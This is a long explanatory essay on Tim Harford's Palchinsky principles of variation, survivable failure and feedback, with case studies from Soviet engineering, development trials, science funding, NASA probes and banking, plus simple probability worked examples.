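# The Palchinsky principles: variation, survivable failure and feedback as a strategy for progress

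## Where the three principles come from

The Palchinsky principles are three rules for tackling problems too complex to solve by planning: try new things, try them at a scale where failure is survivable, and learn from the feedback. Tim Harford, a British economist and *Financial Times* columnist, set them out in 2011 in *Adapt: Why Success Always Starts with Failure*, a popular book that covers the Iraq war, development aid, climate policy, banking and the funding of science. He named them after Peter Palchinsky (1875–1929), a Russian mining engineer who advised the tsar's government and then the Soviet one, criticised both, and was executed by a Soviet firing squad.

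### The rules and the book

Harford comes to the rules by way of Palchinsky's life. Most real-world problems, he writes, are more complex than people think. They have a human side and a local side, and they are likely to change as circumstances change. He then offers three rules as a summary of how Palchinsky dealt with this. A blogger copied out the passage in Interactive Democracy's *Adapt* (2012):

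1. "seek out new ideas and try new things";
2. "when trying something new, do it on a scale where failure is survivable";
3. "seek out feedback and learn from your mistakes as you go along".

*Adapt*, a page of highlights from Harford's book copied out by another reader, diasyrmus, includes the lines that follow, where Harford gives the rules the short names variation, survivability and selection. Selection, the least obvious of the three, means telling success from failure and acting on the difference.

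Later in the book Harford restates the rules with reasons. One should try new things, expecting some to fail, and make failure survivable "because it will be common". This links the first two rules, since anyone who tries many things will fail often and can't keep going for long unless the failures are bearable. The third rule is to make sure "that you know when you've failed", which Harford thinks may be the hardest of all. Arrogant leaders ignore the difference between success and failure, people in denial blur it, and the world is so complicated that even an honest judge can miss it.

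In *Adapt, Why Success Always Begins with Failure*, a 2011 episode of the podcast Development Drums, Harford told Owen Barder that he had set out to write a book about how complex problems get solved. He chose the Iraq war because it looked like an important complex problem, and also covered poverty, climate change, innovation and the financial crisis. He said he noticed only afterwards that people were solving these problems through trial and error, or failing to solve them because they had no process for it. His editor asked why people find trial and error difficult if it matters so much, and that question also shaped the book. Harford said every chapter has a hero because experimenting does not come naturally to most institutions and it takes brave people to make them do it.

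Harford put the thesis more bluntly in *ADAPT*, an interview with the writer Cory Doctorow from the time of the book's release. He said that experimentation, formal or improvised, is the only way forward, and that solutions tend to evolve. To illustrate the difficulty, he used the example of Thomas Thwaites, a student who tried to build a toaster from scratch. Harford treats the intricacy of the economy that produces such objects as a measure of how hard it is to change something in it.

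The support for all this consists mostly of stories. Harford described the book to Barder as "examples, case studies, anecdotes, narratives". Such stories can support more than one conclusion. In *An Uncertain World II*, Slee (2011) observed that one of the book's heroes, the geneticist Mario Capecchi, prevailed by refusing to treat a rejected proposal as a failed experiment. Palchinsky's life is another of these stories and should be read with the same care.

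### Palchinsky's career

The main account of Palchinsky in English is *The Ghost of the Executed Engineer* (Harvard University Press, 1993), a short book by Loren Graham, a historian of science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Graham uses Palchinsky's life to explain what went wrong with Soviet industry.

In 1901 the tsar's government sent Palchinsky to the Donets Basin, the coal region of eastern Ukraine, where output was falling. According to *Stalin's Collision Course With 20th-Century Technology*, a Christian Science Monitor review of Graham's book, he sent back neat tables and drawings showing that the miners lived four families to a house, with earthen floors and poor sanitation. He left out political comment, but the government still dismissed him from the inquiry.

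Accounts differ on why Palchinsky was exiled. The Monitor's reviewer wrote that the authorities sent him to Siberia when he tried to publish his findings in a mining journal. Other accounts place the exile after the revolution of 1905, when the police suspected him of taking part in the uprising but lacked the evidence to try him. The Monitor's review also dates the exile to 1905, so the two stories may well describe one event. He later spent years in western Europe, where he advised the ports of Amsterdam, London and Hamburg, and went home in 1913.

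In 1917 he joined the Provisional Government, which ruled Russia between the fall of the tsar and the Bolshevik seizure of power. The Bolsheviks jailed him. A friend wrote to Lenin that the new state could use his talents, and Palchinsky went on to work for it for some years. He did so with some conviction, because a government committed to science, industry and planning appealed to him, though he did not want the Communist Party to run the professional bodies he belonged to.

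Palchinsky objected to how the Soviet government built its projects. He held that nobody could evaluate an engineering project without looking at the people in it. He thought the workers' training, the managers' motivation and the living conditions of the workers' families all helped decide whether a project succeeded, and were as real as the technical factors. This was a humanitarian position, but he also meant it as a claim about engineering. It put him at odds with a leadership that, according to the Monitor reviewer, judged a project by its size. In 1926 and 1927 he published articles on the steelworks planned at Magnitogorsk, in the Urals, complaining that the government was going ahead without adequate study of the ore, labour supply, transport costs or workers' housing.

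The secret police came to Palchinsky's Leningrad apartment in April 1928. They accused him of leading a conspiracy of engineers to overthrow the government and restore capitalism. There was no public trial. A firing squad shot him in May 1929, on the 22nd or the 24th depending on the account. According to Science Musings' *Martyred by technology run amok* (1993), Graham thinks the state probably killed him because he refused, even under torture, to confess to crimes he had not committed.

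Harford calls Palchinsky a compulsive truth-teller. He told Barder that Palchinsky once drafted a letter to the Soviet leadership explaining that science was more important than socialism, and that his friends talked him out of sending it. Harford remarked, half joking, that Palchinsky "didn't take his own advice" on the second rule, which is to avoid ventures that can finish you off. Palchinsky's life bears him out. He lost a post in 1901 because of his frankness, and it led to his death under Stalin. His habits had changed little in between, but the government he was criticising had become far more dangerous. Whether a failure is survivable depends on the surroundings as well as the size of the venture.

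### The Dnieper dam

To explain survivability, Harford relies on one project from Graham's book, the dam on the Dnieper. Plans for the dam predated Stalin's rule. According to the Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Dnipro Hydroelectric Station*, nineteenth-century planners wanted a dam to submerge the river's rapids and open its whole length to shipping, and the first plans for a power station there date from 1905. In the Soviet period, the authorities accepted a design by the engineer Ivan Aleksandrov, and the state electrification commission included the station among the first ten hydroelectric plants it planned. The site was just below the last rapids, above the city of Zaporizhia.

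Palchinsky was one of many engineers who warned against rushing ahead. They argued that the river would flow too slowly and that nobody had made good studies of how surface and underground water moved through the area. A hydroelectric station's output depends on how much water passes through it and how far the water falls, so planners who were unsure of the flow could not be sure how much power the dam would produce. The engineers also objected to the location. The Monitor's reviewer described the district as sparsely populated and rich in coal, which meant that few people nearby would need the electricity and that it could be generated from coal instead.

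It is less clear what Palchinsky wanted instead. In its notice of Graham's book, American Heritage's *Why The Soviet Union Died* says he lobbied for a thorough study of each project's economic and human costs, and of other ways to do it. Harford, more concretely, told Barder that Palchinsky would have responded to a plan for a gigantic dam by saying that not much was known about the region's geology and that it might be better to build a small dam first, or several. Builders could learn about the ground, the river and the costs from a small dam while there was still time to change the plan. But Harford was speaking loosely, about "some project", and ended the example with "that kind of thing", so it is safer to read it as a sketch of Palchinsky's attitude than as a proposal he made for the Dnieper.

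Harford writes that Stalin "simply wanted the world's largest hydroelectric project" and ordered the work to proceed. Construction started in 1927, and the station was producing power by October 1932. The project ran late and far over budget. The state forced some 10,000 farmers off their land with little or no compensation, and made those who would not volunteer work on the site. Conditions for the workers were dreadful. Writing of Stalin's great projects in general, Graham says that relocated workers lacked proper housing, especially for the winters, and that many died of exposure and disease. Stalin accepted those deaths to get the projects built. Graham writes that Palchinsky saw in them "irrationality, inefficiency, and injustice".

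The station was for a short time the largest of its kind in the world. In August 1941, with the German army at Zaporizhia, Stalin's secret police blew up the dam, as Engelsberg Ideas' *The mighty Dnieper's war stories* recounts. Soviet engineers rebuilt it after the war, and it was still generating electricity when the World Bank (2010) described its own project to renovate the chain of stations that includes the dam.

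The Monitor's reviewer credits Palchinsky with predictions of collapse that came back to haunt the Soviet Union. One of the other projects, a canal to the White Sea, plainly failed because it was too shallow for ocean-going ships. The Dnieper dam is harder to judge. It worked, and judged by size it was a triumph on the day it opened. The case against it is that it took too much money and too many lives for what it produced. Making that case properly would require knowing how much money and how many lives coal-fired plants or smaller dams would have taken, but nobody built them in its place, so there was nothing to compare it with.

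### How much of this is Palchinsky's

Harford, not Palchinsky, formulated the three principles, and he named them after Palchinsky. In the book, he says that Palchinsky's method "could be summarised as" three principles. He was more explicit with Barder, saying that the nature of Palchinsky's criticisms "pointed me in the direction of successful principles for adapting" and that a student of evolutionary biology would arrive at the same list.

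Palchinsky's name suits some of the principles better than others. Selection fits him best, because his survey of the miners was feedback from the ground about what was going wrong, and he kept giving such feedback to governments that did not want it. Harford adds that when Donets miners struck in the last years of the Soviet Union, some ninety years after the survey, they were living "in the same conditions", which he takes as a sign that the system could not adapt. Survivability also fits, if one accepts the story about small dams. The case for variation is weaker, because Palchinsky wanted officials to study the alternatives before they built anything, which is different from building several and seeing which works.

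The difference matters because Palchinsky also had very large ambitions for his profession, which Graham describes in a passage that Saint-Andre quotes in *Revolt of the Engineers, Part III*. Engineers had been passive, solving the technical problems that higher authorities handed them. Palchinsky wanted the engineer to become "an active economic and industrial planner" who would suggest where development should happen and what form it should take. He and his colleagues thought that the Soviet state's commitment to central planning offered them an unusual opening. The columnist at Science Musings, who grew up in the Tennessee Valley, wrote that the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American government's huge programme of dams and regional development in the 1930s, was exactly the kind of centrally planned undertaking Palchinsky had called for. The comparison is the columnist's own, but it is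 hard to reconcile with the image of Palchinsky as a champion of small experiments.

Harford starts from nearly the opposite view. He writes early in *Adapt* that the trouble with expert judgement lies less with the experts than with the world, which is "simply too complicated for anyone to analyse with much success". Palchinsky thought that the right experts, looking at the right things, could analyse it rather well. Both men would have told Stalin to stop and find out more about the river, Palchinsky chiefly through a better survey and Harford through a trial.

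The three rules also leave out the purpose of Palchinsky's work. Selection requires a standard of success, which the rules do not supply. Palchinsky wanted efficient enterprises and satisfied workers, and believed that the first depended on the second, whereas Stalin's standard was size. A ministry could try many designs, keep each trial small and drop whichever produced the least steel per rouble, following all three rules while housing its workers in squalor. Harford could fairly answer that he was describing a method and leaving the ends to others. He does mention the "human dimension" of problems just before he states the rules, but the rules themselves omit it, although it was central to Palchinsky's engineering.

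Graham concludes that Palchinsky "badly misunderstood the political course of the Soviet Union", because his plans for engineers needed a society that left the professions alone and a government willing to take advice from outside official circles. Harford's third rule is to seek out feedback, but Palchinsky was offering feedback to a man who had not sought it, and the rule is of little use to someone in his position.

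Harford does not claim to have invented the underlying idea. When Barder asked whether he was simply applying Charles Darwin and the economist Friedrich Hayek to more things, he replied that "conceptually it's a Darwinian view", and agreed about Hayek too. Variation and selection are standard terms in evolutionary biology. Survivability fits less neatly, because natural selection works by letting individuals die while the population carries on, whereas a government or firm has to survive its own failures to learn from them. From Hayek, Harford took the argument of a 1945 essay that much vital economic knowledge is local and cannot be gathered at the centre. He told Doctorow that he felt sick at having used this argument against Salvador Allende's Chile without mentioning that Hayek later praised Augusto Pinochet, the dictator who overthrew Allende. Harford thought *Adapt* was new in arguing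 that trial and error matters a great deal in the economy, which by his reckoning only a minority of economists do, and in trying to explain why people do so little of it.

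## Trying many things and learning which ones work

Variation and selection depend on each other, as Harford (2011) illustrated in a TED talk, *Trial, error and the God complex*, with the example of a nozzle. At a factory near Liverpool, Unilever made detergent powder by pumping liquid detergent through a nozzle at high pressure, and the spray dried into powder. Unilever hired experts to calculate the best shape for the nozzle, but they couldn't solve the physics. So the company made ten random variations on the nozzle, tried them all and kept the one that worked best. It then made ten variations on that one and repeated the process. After 45 rounds it had a nozzle, shaped a bit like a chess piece, that worked brilliantly, though nobody understood why.

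Harford took the story from the geneticist Steve Jones, who worked at the factory after leaving school. In a public lecture, *Is Human Evolution Over?* (2015), Jones recalled that the old nozzles blocked, produced grains of uneven size and wore out quickly. The engineers made copies with a different length, a shifted constriction or scratches on the inside, and after each round they kept the best and melted down the other nine. Jones thought the final nozzle was probably a hundred times better than the original. An earlier version of his account, which a blogger reposted in *From The End Of Evolution?* (2012), credits biologists instead of engineers and puts the first improvement at perhaps 1 or 2%. Compounded over 45 rounds, a 2% gain per round would make a nozzle only about 2.4 times better. A hundredfold improvement would require an average gain of nearly 11% per round, so either the later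 rounds gained far more than the first or the hundredfold figure is only a rough estimate.

Unilever needed both variation and testing. Without tests, it could not have known which of 450 random nozzles worked, and testing the old nozzle 450 times would only have confirmed that it was bad. But the method is easier to apply to nozzles than to dams or wars, because a nozzle costs much less, a bad one hurts nobody, and a trial run shows whether it blocks.

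### What more tries buy

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If each try has a 5% chance, twenty tries give a 64% chance of at least one success, forty give 87% and sixty give 95%.

These figures depend heavily on the tries being independent. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all the tries share a fatal flaw, and that each has its 5% chance of success only if the flaw is absent. Twenty tries then have a 0.7 × 64%, or about 45%, chance of producing a success, and no number of tries can raise that above 70%. In general, if the shared flaw has probability q, the chance of success is (1 − q) × (1 − (1 − p)^n), which never exceeds 1 − q. With sixty tries, the chance is 67%. Adding sixty more would raise it by about three percentage points, while halving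 the risk of the shared flaw would raise it by fourteen.

Someone who wants variation should look for approaches that rest on different assumptions, which is harder than finding many approaches. Twenty proposals from people with the same training and the same theory of the problem may be worth only a few independent ones. The nozzle makers had a mild form of this difficulty. They started every round from the last winner, so they were unlikely to find a good design that looked nothing like it.

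### What a poor test lets through

Someone then has to pick out the successes, and tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose 10 of 100 ideas are good and a test passes 8 of them. The reliability of a pass then depends mostly on how many of the 90 bad ideas also pass.

| Share of bad ideas that pass | Good ideas passed | Bad ideas passed | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |
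| 30% | 8 | 27 | 23% |
| 30%, with two passes required | 6.4 | 8.1 | 44% |

With the weaker test, more than three-quarters of the apparent successes are failures. The problem is worse with bolder ideas, because fewer of them are good. If only one idea in 100 is good, just 14% of the ideas that pass even the stricter test are good. Anyone who tries more long shots therefore also needs a better test.

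Testing can also lead people to abandon good ideas. *Adapt* praises Google for dropping its failures, and cites a website that listed the first version of Android, Google's phone software, among the worst technology products of 2009. Slee pointed out that by this logic Google should have abandoned Android. Google kept working on it, and by 2011 it was the most widely used smartphone system in the world.

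Repeating a weak test helps a good deal, as the last row of the table shows, though it also loses more good ideas. Repetition helps only if the errors are independent. If the test is wrong in the same direction each time, repeating it just makes people more confident in the wrong answer.

### The Kenyan textbooks

Research on school textbooks seems to have gone wrong in this way. *Many Children Left Behind?* (Glewwe, Kremer and Moulin, 2007) cites reviews of earlier research in poor countries that found benefits from textbooks in 15 of 18 studies, 14 of 22 and 19 of 26. Most of this research compared pupils or schools that already had books with those that didn't. If parents buy books mainly for children who are doing well, such comparisons will make books look useful even if they don't help.

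Glewwe and his colleagues studied a programme that a Dutch charity was running in 100 rural Kenyan schools. The organisers listed the schools alphabetically within each area and gave textbooks to every fourth one in early 1996, which left 75 for comparison. The chosen schools got roughly one book for every two pupils in the subjects covered. After a year, their average scores were 0.02 standard deviations higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The most precise of the researchers' three methods ruled out a gain of 0.07 or more. A gain of 0.1 would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to the 54th. The older kind of comparison suggested a benefit when the researchers tried it on the schools that had received no books from the programme, where pupils who owned an English textbook scored 0.18 standard deviations higher in English.

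The books helped stronger pupils more than the average pupil. Their effect rose by 0.057 standard deviations for every standard deviation by which a pupil had started ahead, and pupils in the selective final year were more likely to go on to secondary school with the books. The books were in English, most pupils' third language, and many children could not read them. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, calculates that the books raised scores for the top fifth of pupils by 3.56 standard deviations per $100 spent. They are therefore very good value for a charity that wants to get bright rural children into secondary school, although they fail one that wants to help the typical child.

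Splitting the results by type of pupil is risky, because anyone who tries enough splits will find one that seems to show a benefit. Glewwe and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a pupil's earlier score is the natural split. Their finding is more credible because the secondary-school result is consistent with it.

On Development Drums, Harford said that the researchers next tried colourful flip charts, which did no good either, and then worming tablets, which did help. The textbooks and flip charts were meant to make up for a lack of learning materials, while the tablets were based on a different diagnosis, that parasites were keeping children out of school or leaving them too undernourished to concentrate. Harford added that, as far as he knew, this work had been replicated too little, and that development research lacked the institutions to replicate it.

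### How people take failure

People may not learn from a trial even when its result is clear. In *Not Learning From Failure—the Greatest Failure of All* (2019), the psychologists Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach asked people questions with two possible answers and told them whether they had chosen correctly. With only two options, either response reveals the right answer, yet a later test showed that people learned less when told they were wrong. They learned as much from other people's failures as from other people's successes, which suggests that wounded pride made them stop paying attention to their own failures. Nina Keith and colleagues replicated the effect in 2022 and found that it was weaker when the feedback stated the correct answer.

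People also expect too much of failure. In *The Exaggerated Benefits of Failure* (2024), Eskreis-Winkler and colleagues found that people overestimate how often those who fail a professional exam go on to pass it. This casts doubt on the popular advice to fail early and often, which tends to assume that people will learn from their failures. If pride stops them from learning, one remedy is to have someone else read the results.

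Harford's TED talk includes a story about experts who had a stake in the answer and were ready to act on weak evidence as long as it agreed with them. The doctor Archie Cochrane ran a trial to test whether patients recovered better from heart attacks at home or in a specialised hospital unit. He told his colleagues that the early figures, though not statistically significant, showed that home was more dangerous, and they demanded that he stop the trial at once. He then revealed that he had swapped the columns and that the hospital actually looked worse.

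### Scientists with room to fail

Funders can make failure easier to bear. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically pays for a specific project for about three years and is unforgiving at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, funds a person for five years. Its first review is lenient, it gives detailed feedback, and it continues funding for two years after deciding to drop someone.

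Azoulay and colleagues compared 69 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 348 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI's choices, and looked at how each scientist's output changed. They estimate that an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 97%. The gap opened only four or five years after the appointment, so it would not have shown up in a three-year review.

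The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before, which Azoulay and colleagues take as a sign of riskier work. But they published about that many more papers overall, so volume alone could explain most of the increase. The subject keywords of their papers are better evidence of exploration, because they overlapped about 10% less with those of their own earlier work.

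HHMI's judges may simply be good at spotting people who are about to do something new, since they did not choose scientists at random. HHMI scientists also had lavish budgets and published no more papers per dollar than those on NIH grants. Because HHMI offers freedom, security and rich feedback together, the study can't show which of them matters. It is better evidence for the combination of variation, survivability and selection than for any one of them, and only for scientists who were already outstanding.

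### Can everyone experiment at once?

Slee's main objection to *Adapt* is that trial and error cannot be the best strategy at every level of a system. He imagines an economy in which a government directs firms and firms direct employees. The government and the firms can each leave decisions to the level below, which he calls trial and error, or dictate them, which he calls putting all the eggs in one basket. If trial and error is best for the government, it should let firms choose their own strategy. If some firms that experiment and some that dictate then succeed, trial and error can work for a firm but is not the best strategy. If only the firms that experiment succeed, the government should order every firm to experiment, which means putting all its own eggs in one basket.

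The proof has a gap, because both kinds of firm can succeed sometimes while one kind succeeds much more often. If 30% of experimenting firms prosper and 5% of the others do, a firm that wants to prosper should experiment, even though there will be many counterexamples.

The second half of the argument relies on a broad sense of "one basket". A single basket is dangerous because everything in it breaks together. If a government ordered every firm to experiment, it would fix their method, but their products, prices and suppliers would continue to vary. The order would still carry some risk, because firms that all tested in the same way could all miss the same thing. The government would also have to know that experimenting was best, which it could hardly learn without first letting firms that experiment compete with firms that don't. It would also have reason to let a few firms do otherwise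 in case conditions changed.

A weaker version of Slee's point still holds, that a system that experiments has to tolerate members who don't. One of his examples is the geneticist Capecchi. According to Azoulay and colleagues, Capecchi asked the NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two and urged him to drop the third, which was to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all the money into the third anyway. He later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if it had failed. It worked, the NIH renewed the grant in 1984, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2007. Slee contrasts him with the choreographer Twyla Tharp, whose show *Movin' Out* got bad reviews in Chicago. She accepted the criticism and reworked the show, which became a hit on Broadway. Harford admires both, though only Tharp listened to her critics.

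The two cases are less alike than Slee suggests. Tharp's critics had seen the show, so their reviews were feedback on a trial. Capecchi's reviewers were predicting the result of an experiment nobody had run, and running it was in the spirit of Harford's rules. But he broke the rule on survivability by staking his laboratory on one project. The NIH, with thousands of other grants, could easily have absorbed the loss.

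Harford knows that the interests of the group and the individual can diverge. A sympathetic review, *Harford's Adapt*, quotes his remark that a guppy about to be eaten gets little consolation from the thought that its failure helps better-camouflaged relatives thrive.

Slee's other main example is Wal-Mart. *Adapt* praises the grocery chain Whole Foods for letting its teams make their own decisions, but Wal-Mart grew enormous by centralising decisions, even controlling the temperature of every store from its headquarters in Arkansas. Harford concedes in the book that Wal-Mart is very profitable, and says that it still experiments but has centralised the process. Slee replies that Harford treats experimenting and decentralising as the same thing until he reaches a case where a company does one without the other. That is a fair criticism of the book, but it only slightly weakens the principles,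 which don't specify who should run the trials. The Kenyan trial needed central control, because the schools could not choose whether to get books. Harford defends this by saying that there were never enough books for every school, and that a lottery is a fair way to share them out.

Slee also accuses Harford of picking cases in which experiment succeeded or central planning failed. The criticism is fair, because success stories alone can't show how often the method works. Some of Harford's broader evidence is also weak. In the TED talk, he attributes America's wealth to trial and error and cites the fact that a tenth of American businesses disappear every year. Closing firms at random could produce the same figure. To show selection, he would need evidence that the firms that closed were worse than those that stayed open.

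Barder asked Harford how an organisation would know that it had decentralised enough. Harford said he had no easy answer. He thought delegation often helps, because different people try different things and those on the spot see what works, but that it needs monitoring, which colleagues often do best. He thought aid agencies should worry less about how far to decentralise and more about getting their feedback to work. Nobody minds that coffee chains don't coordinate, for example, because customers reward the ones that do well.

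## Keeping failure survivable

The rule that failure should be survivable is incomplete unless it specifies who must survive. In his interview with Doctorow, Harford gave the example of Johannes Gutenberg, who invented the movable-type printing press but went bankrupt, partly because of the debts he ran up to print his Bible. His imitators found that printing papal indulgences was more profitable, and printing flourished without him.

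A failure is survivable for a person, firm or whole system that can try again afterwards. Otherwise it is ruin. A drug company can survive a trial that kills a patient, and an economy can survive the company's bankruptcy, so the same event may be ruin for one and a lesson for another. The trial itself doesn't have to continue, and people who wouldn't abandon it whatever the result aren't really testing anything.

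Failures can be frequent and still survivable. *Big Is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes how easily a thing breaks from how easily people can restore it. A resettable fuse breaks easily but soon works again, whereas a diamond is very hard to break and impossible to mend. Following Harford's rule means preferring things that people can restore, even if they break more easily.

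### The mathematics of ruin

If each try carries a probability q of ruin, the chance of surviving n tries is (1 − q)^n. When q is 1%, the chance of surviving 100 tries is only 37%, and the chance of survival drops below half at the 69th try. For a 90% chance of surviving 100 tries, the risk per try would have to be about 0.1%.

More tries raise the chance of at least one success, but they also raise the chance of ruin, so it matters which comes first. Suppose each try brings success with probability p, ruin with probability q, and otherwise a harmless failure, after which the person tries again with the same odds. The chance S that success comes before ruin then satisfies S = p + (1 − p − q)S, which gives S = p/(p + q).

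If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and a 1% chance of ruin, success comes before ruin 83% of the time. If the chances are 0.5% and 0.1%, the figure is still 83%, but the outcome takes longer to arrive. Caution therefore helps only if it cuts the risk of ruin by a larger proportion than it cuts the chance of success.

So far the person has learned nothing from failing, and the chance of ruin before success is 17%. If each harmless failure instead cuts the risk of ruin on the next try by a fifth, that chance falls to 4%. If the risk of ruin stays at 1% per try but each harmless failure adds one percentage point to the chance of success, the chance of ruin before success is 9%.

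Only harmless failures can help in this way, because someone who is ruined can't use the lesson. A long run of harmless failures is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Someone who runs a 3% risk of ruin on every try has about a 5% chance of surviving 100 tries, so 100 safe tries don't rule out a risk of 2% or so.

### Starting small

Making each try small, or running it somewhere safe, reduces the risk of ruin, but some faults appear only at full size or over the full length of time. NASA's Mars Observer, a probe launched in September 1992, stopped communicating on 21 August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars.

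NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) gives a slow leak as the most likely cause, though the board could not prove it. On this account, oxidiser crept past the valves meant to hold it back during eleven months in the cold, and condensed in the pipes. When the spacecraft pressurised its tanks, the gas swept this oxidiser into the fuel line, where the two liquids ignited and burst the pipe. A separate board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, reached broadly the same view, according to JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified*.

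After the loss, JPL tested identical valves. The results implied that one or two grams of oxidiser could have leaked through during the flight even if every valve was working, and the board considered a few tenths of a gram dangerous. But when an air force laboratory mixed the two liquids in similar pipes, most tests produced no surge in pressure.

A ground test could have revealed the danger to the probe, since JPL later found the leak in tests on the ground. Engineers had accepted the valves because similar ones worked on satellites in Earth orbit, where the pipes stay warm and regular purging clears them. The board found no record that anyone had checked whether the assembled pressurisation system worked. A small trial can reveal a fault like this one, but only if someone thinks to reproduce the conditions that cause it.

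Two precautions may have made things worse. The original plan was to pressurise the tanks five days after launch, but JPL put this off until just before arrival because leaking propellants can form salts that make the pressure regulator leak. If the board is right about the cause, the delay gave the oxidiser eleven months to build up. The spacecraft also switched off its transmitter to protect it from shock while the tanks were pressurised, so engineers had no data from the moment of failure. The board thought the cause would very likely have been known if the transmitter had stayed on.

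Harford mentions a similar case, the fire on the Piper Alpha oil rig. The rig's huge seawater pumps might have prevented the disaster, but the crew kept them off by default because they were dangerous to divers.

### Separating the parts

Decoupling means separating the parts of a system so that the failure of one does not bring down the others. Harford's example is a 2005 attempt at a domino-toppling record, for which a hundred volunteers spent two months setting up 4,155,476 dominoes in a Dutch exhibition hall. A sparrow flew in and knocked one over, but safety gates stopped the collapse after 23,000 had fallen, about half a percent of the total.

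The investment bank Lehman Brothers had nothing like these gates when it failed in September 2008. Its European arm held more than $40 billion in cash, shares and other assets for clients. The bankruptcy froze these assets, which put some clients at risk of bankruptcy too. Lehman had a million derivatives contracts open and was responsible for one in eight trades on the London Stock Exchange. Tony Lomas, the insolvency accountant who took over the European business, said a manual explaining what to do in a bankruptcy would have made his job easier. Harford wants looser connections between banks so that a bank like Lehman can fail safely.

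Connections between banks can greatly raise the chance that they all fail together. Suppose each of ten banks has a 5% chance of failing on its own in a given year. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about one in ten trillion. If the failure of any one would bring down the rest, that chance is about 40%.

But a system often needs its connections to work. Domino topplers remove the gates just before the show because the stones are meant to knock each other over, and banks that never dealt with one another would be of little use to their customers. Some connections are also hard to see. Before the crisis, regulators required banks with riskier portfolios to hold more capital, and treated portfolios as safer if they were covered by credit default swaps, a form of insurance against default. Each rule seemed sensible, but when a single big bond insurer got into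 trouble, Harford says, the rules obliged everyone to sell the same assets at once.

In 2008 governments rescued banks by guaranteeing their debts and injecting capital. Harford accepts that this prevented a worse crash, but he thinks creditors learned from it that they could lend to anyone and taxpayers would cover the losses. Such rescues weaken selection because they save bad banks along with good ones. Decoupling allows a bank to fail while the financial system survives.

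### Repairing the damage

A failure can be repaired only if the means of repair survive it. NASA's Viking 1 lander operated on Mars for more than six years, and engineers could send it new instructions by radio. By 1982 its batteries were wearing out. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) reports that on 19 November engineers sent new instructions for charging them, though NASA's mission page dates the faulty command to 11 November. The instructions overwrote the settings that kept the lander's main antenna pointing at Earth. One of its two receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to that antenna, so the engineers had no reliable way to send a correction and gave up after trying for four months.

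They had prepared for a loss of contact. In January 1982, worried that the remaining receiver might fail, they had programmed the lander to start transmitting by itself if it received nothing from Earth for about two months. JPL said in *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) that it would listen for this signal in May. But the signal also had to go through the main antenna, so the backup was useless if that antenna was misdirected.

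NASA lost another spacecraft in a similar way in 2006. According to Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure*, a mistake in a June update to the orbiter's computer started a chain of events that eventually left it without battery power. Staff had followed the standard procedures, which were not good enough to catch the error.

The ability to repair Viking 1 was still worth having, because its batteries were failing anyway and the engineers could have done nothing about them without sending new instructions. But a repair system needs to be independent of the parts it repairs, and an update that can disable the repair system deserves as much caution as the original launch.

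### Projects that cannot be divided

Some projects are hard to try on a small scale. For example, a half-built dam generates no electricity. A planner can sometimes build a smaller dam first, as Harford suggested when discussing the Dnieper, but eventually someone has to decide whether to build the large one.

Ansar and colleagues argue that big investments are fragile, meaning random events easily harm them. Such projects take years to plan, build and run, and things can go wrong at every stage. Motorola spent $6 billion on Iridium, a satellite network that went bankrupt within three years of its launch and wiped out nearly $10 billion of equity. The German steelmaker ThyssenKrupp spent over $11 billion entering the American and Brazilian markets. By June 2012 its survival was in doubt, and it later sold its American plant to rivals at a steep discount.

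Two famous failures prove little, since anyone could cite two famous successes. The main evidence in *Big Is Fragile* is a dataset of 245 big dams. Ansar and colleagues conclude that big investments fail to deliver the efficiency and scale their planners hoped for, and can do long-term harm to the companies and countries that make them. They accept that economies of scale exist, but argue that the added exposure to risk outweighs them.

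This evidence suggests that big projects disappoint, but it doesn't show that they ruin their owners. Ansar and colleagues count an investment as broken when its costs exceed its benefits, and an owner can survive that. Iridium went bankrupt, but its backer Motorola did not. The sample also includes only big dams, so it is hard to say how much their size contributed to the poor results.

When a project can't be divided, its planners can still get feedback from similar projects elsewhere. A country may build only one giant dam, but its planners can treat the hundreds built around the world as the trials they can't run themselves. If most of those dams cost more than they were worth, the planners need a good reason to expect theirs to do better. This comparison helps them decide whether to build, but it won't protect them if they build and the project fails. To survive that failure, they need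 to keep the project small compared with what they can afford to lose.

### Trial without error

Insisting on safety can also be dangerous. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky objected to the demand that people know a thing is safe before they try it, which he called "trial without error". He held that avoiding all risk is the riskiest course. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) denied that the accident had refuted this view. He thought it showed that risk is part of life.

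Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) argues that a ban on errors amounts to a ban on trials, because nobody can be sure how a new thing will turn out before trying it. Existing dangers then remain, because people who might have found something safer never get the chance. In one of his examples, described in a profile on the website Contemporary Thinkers, a government bans a very slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, and manufacturers may replace it with one that people know much less about. Wildavsky usually preferred learning from errors and recovering from them, which he called resilience, to trying to predict and prevent every harm.

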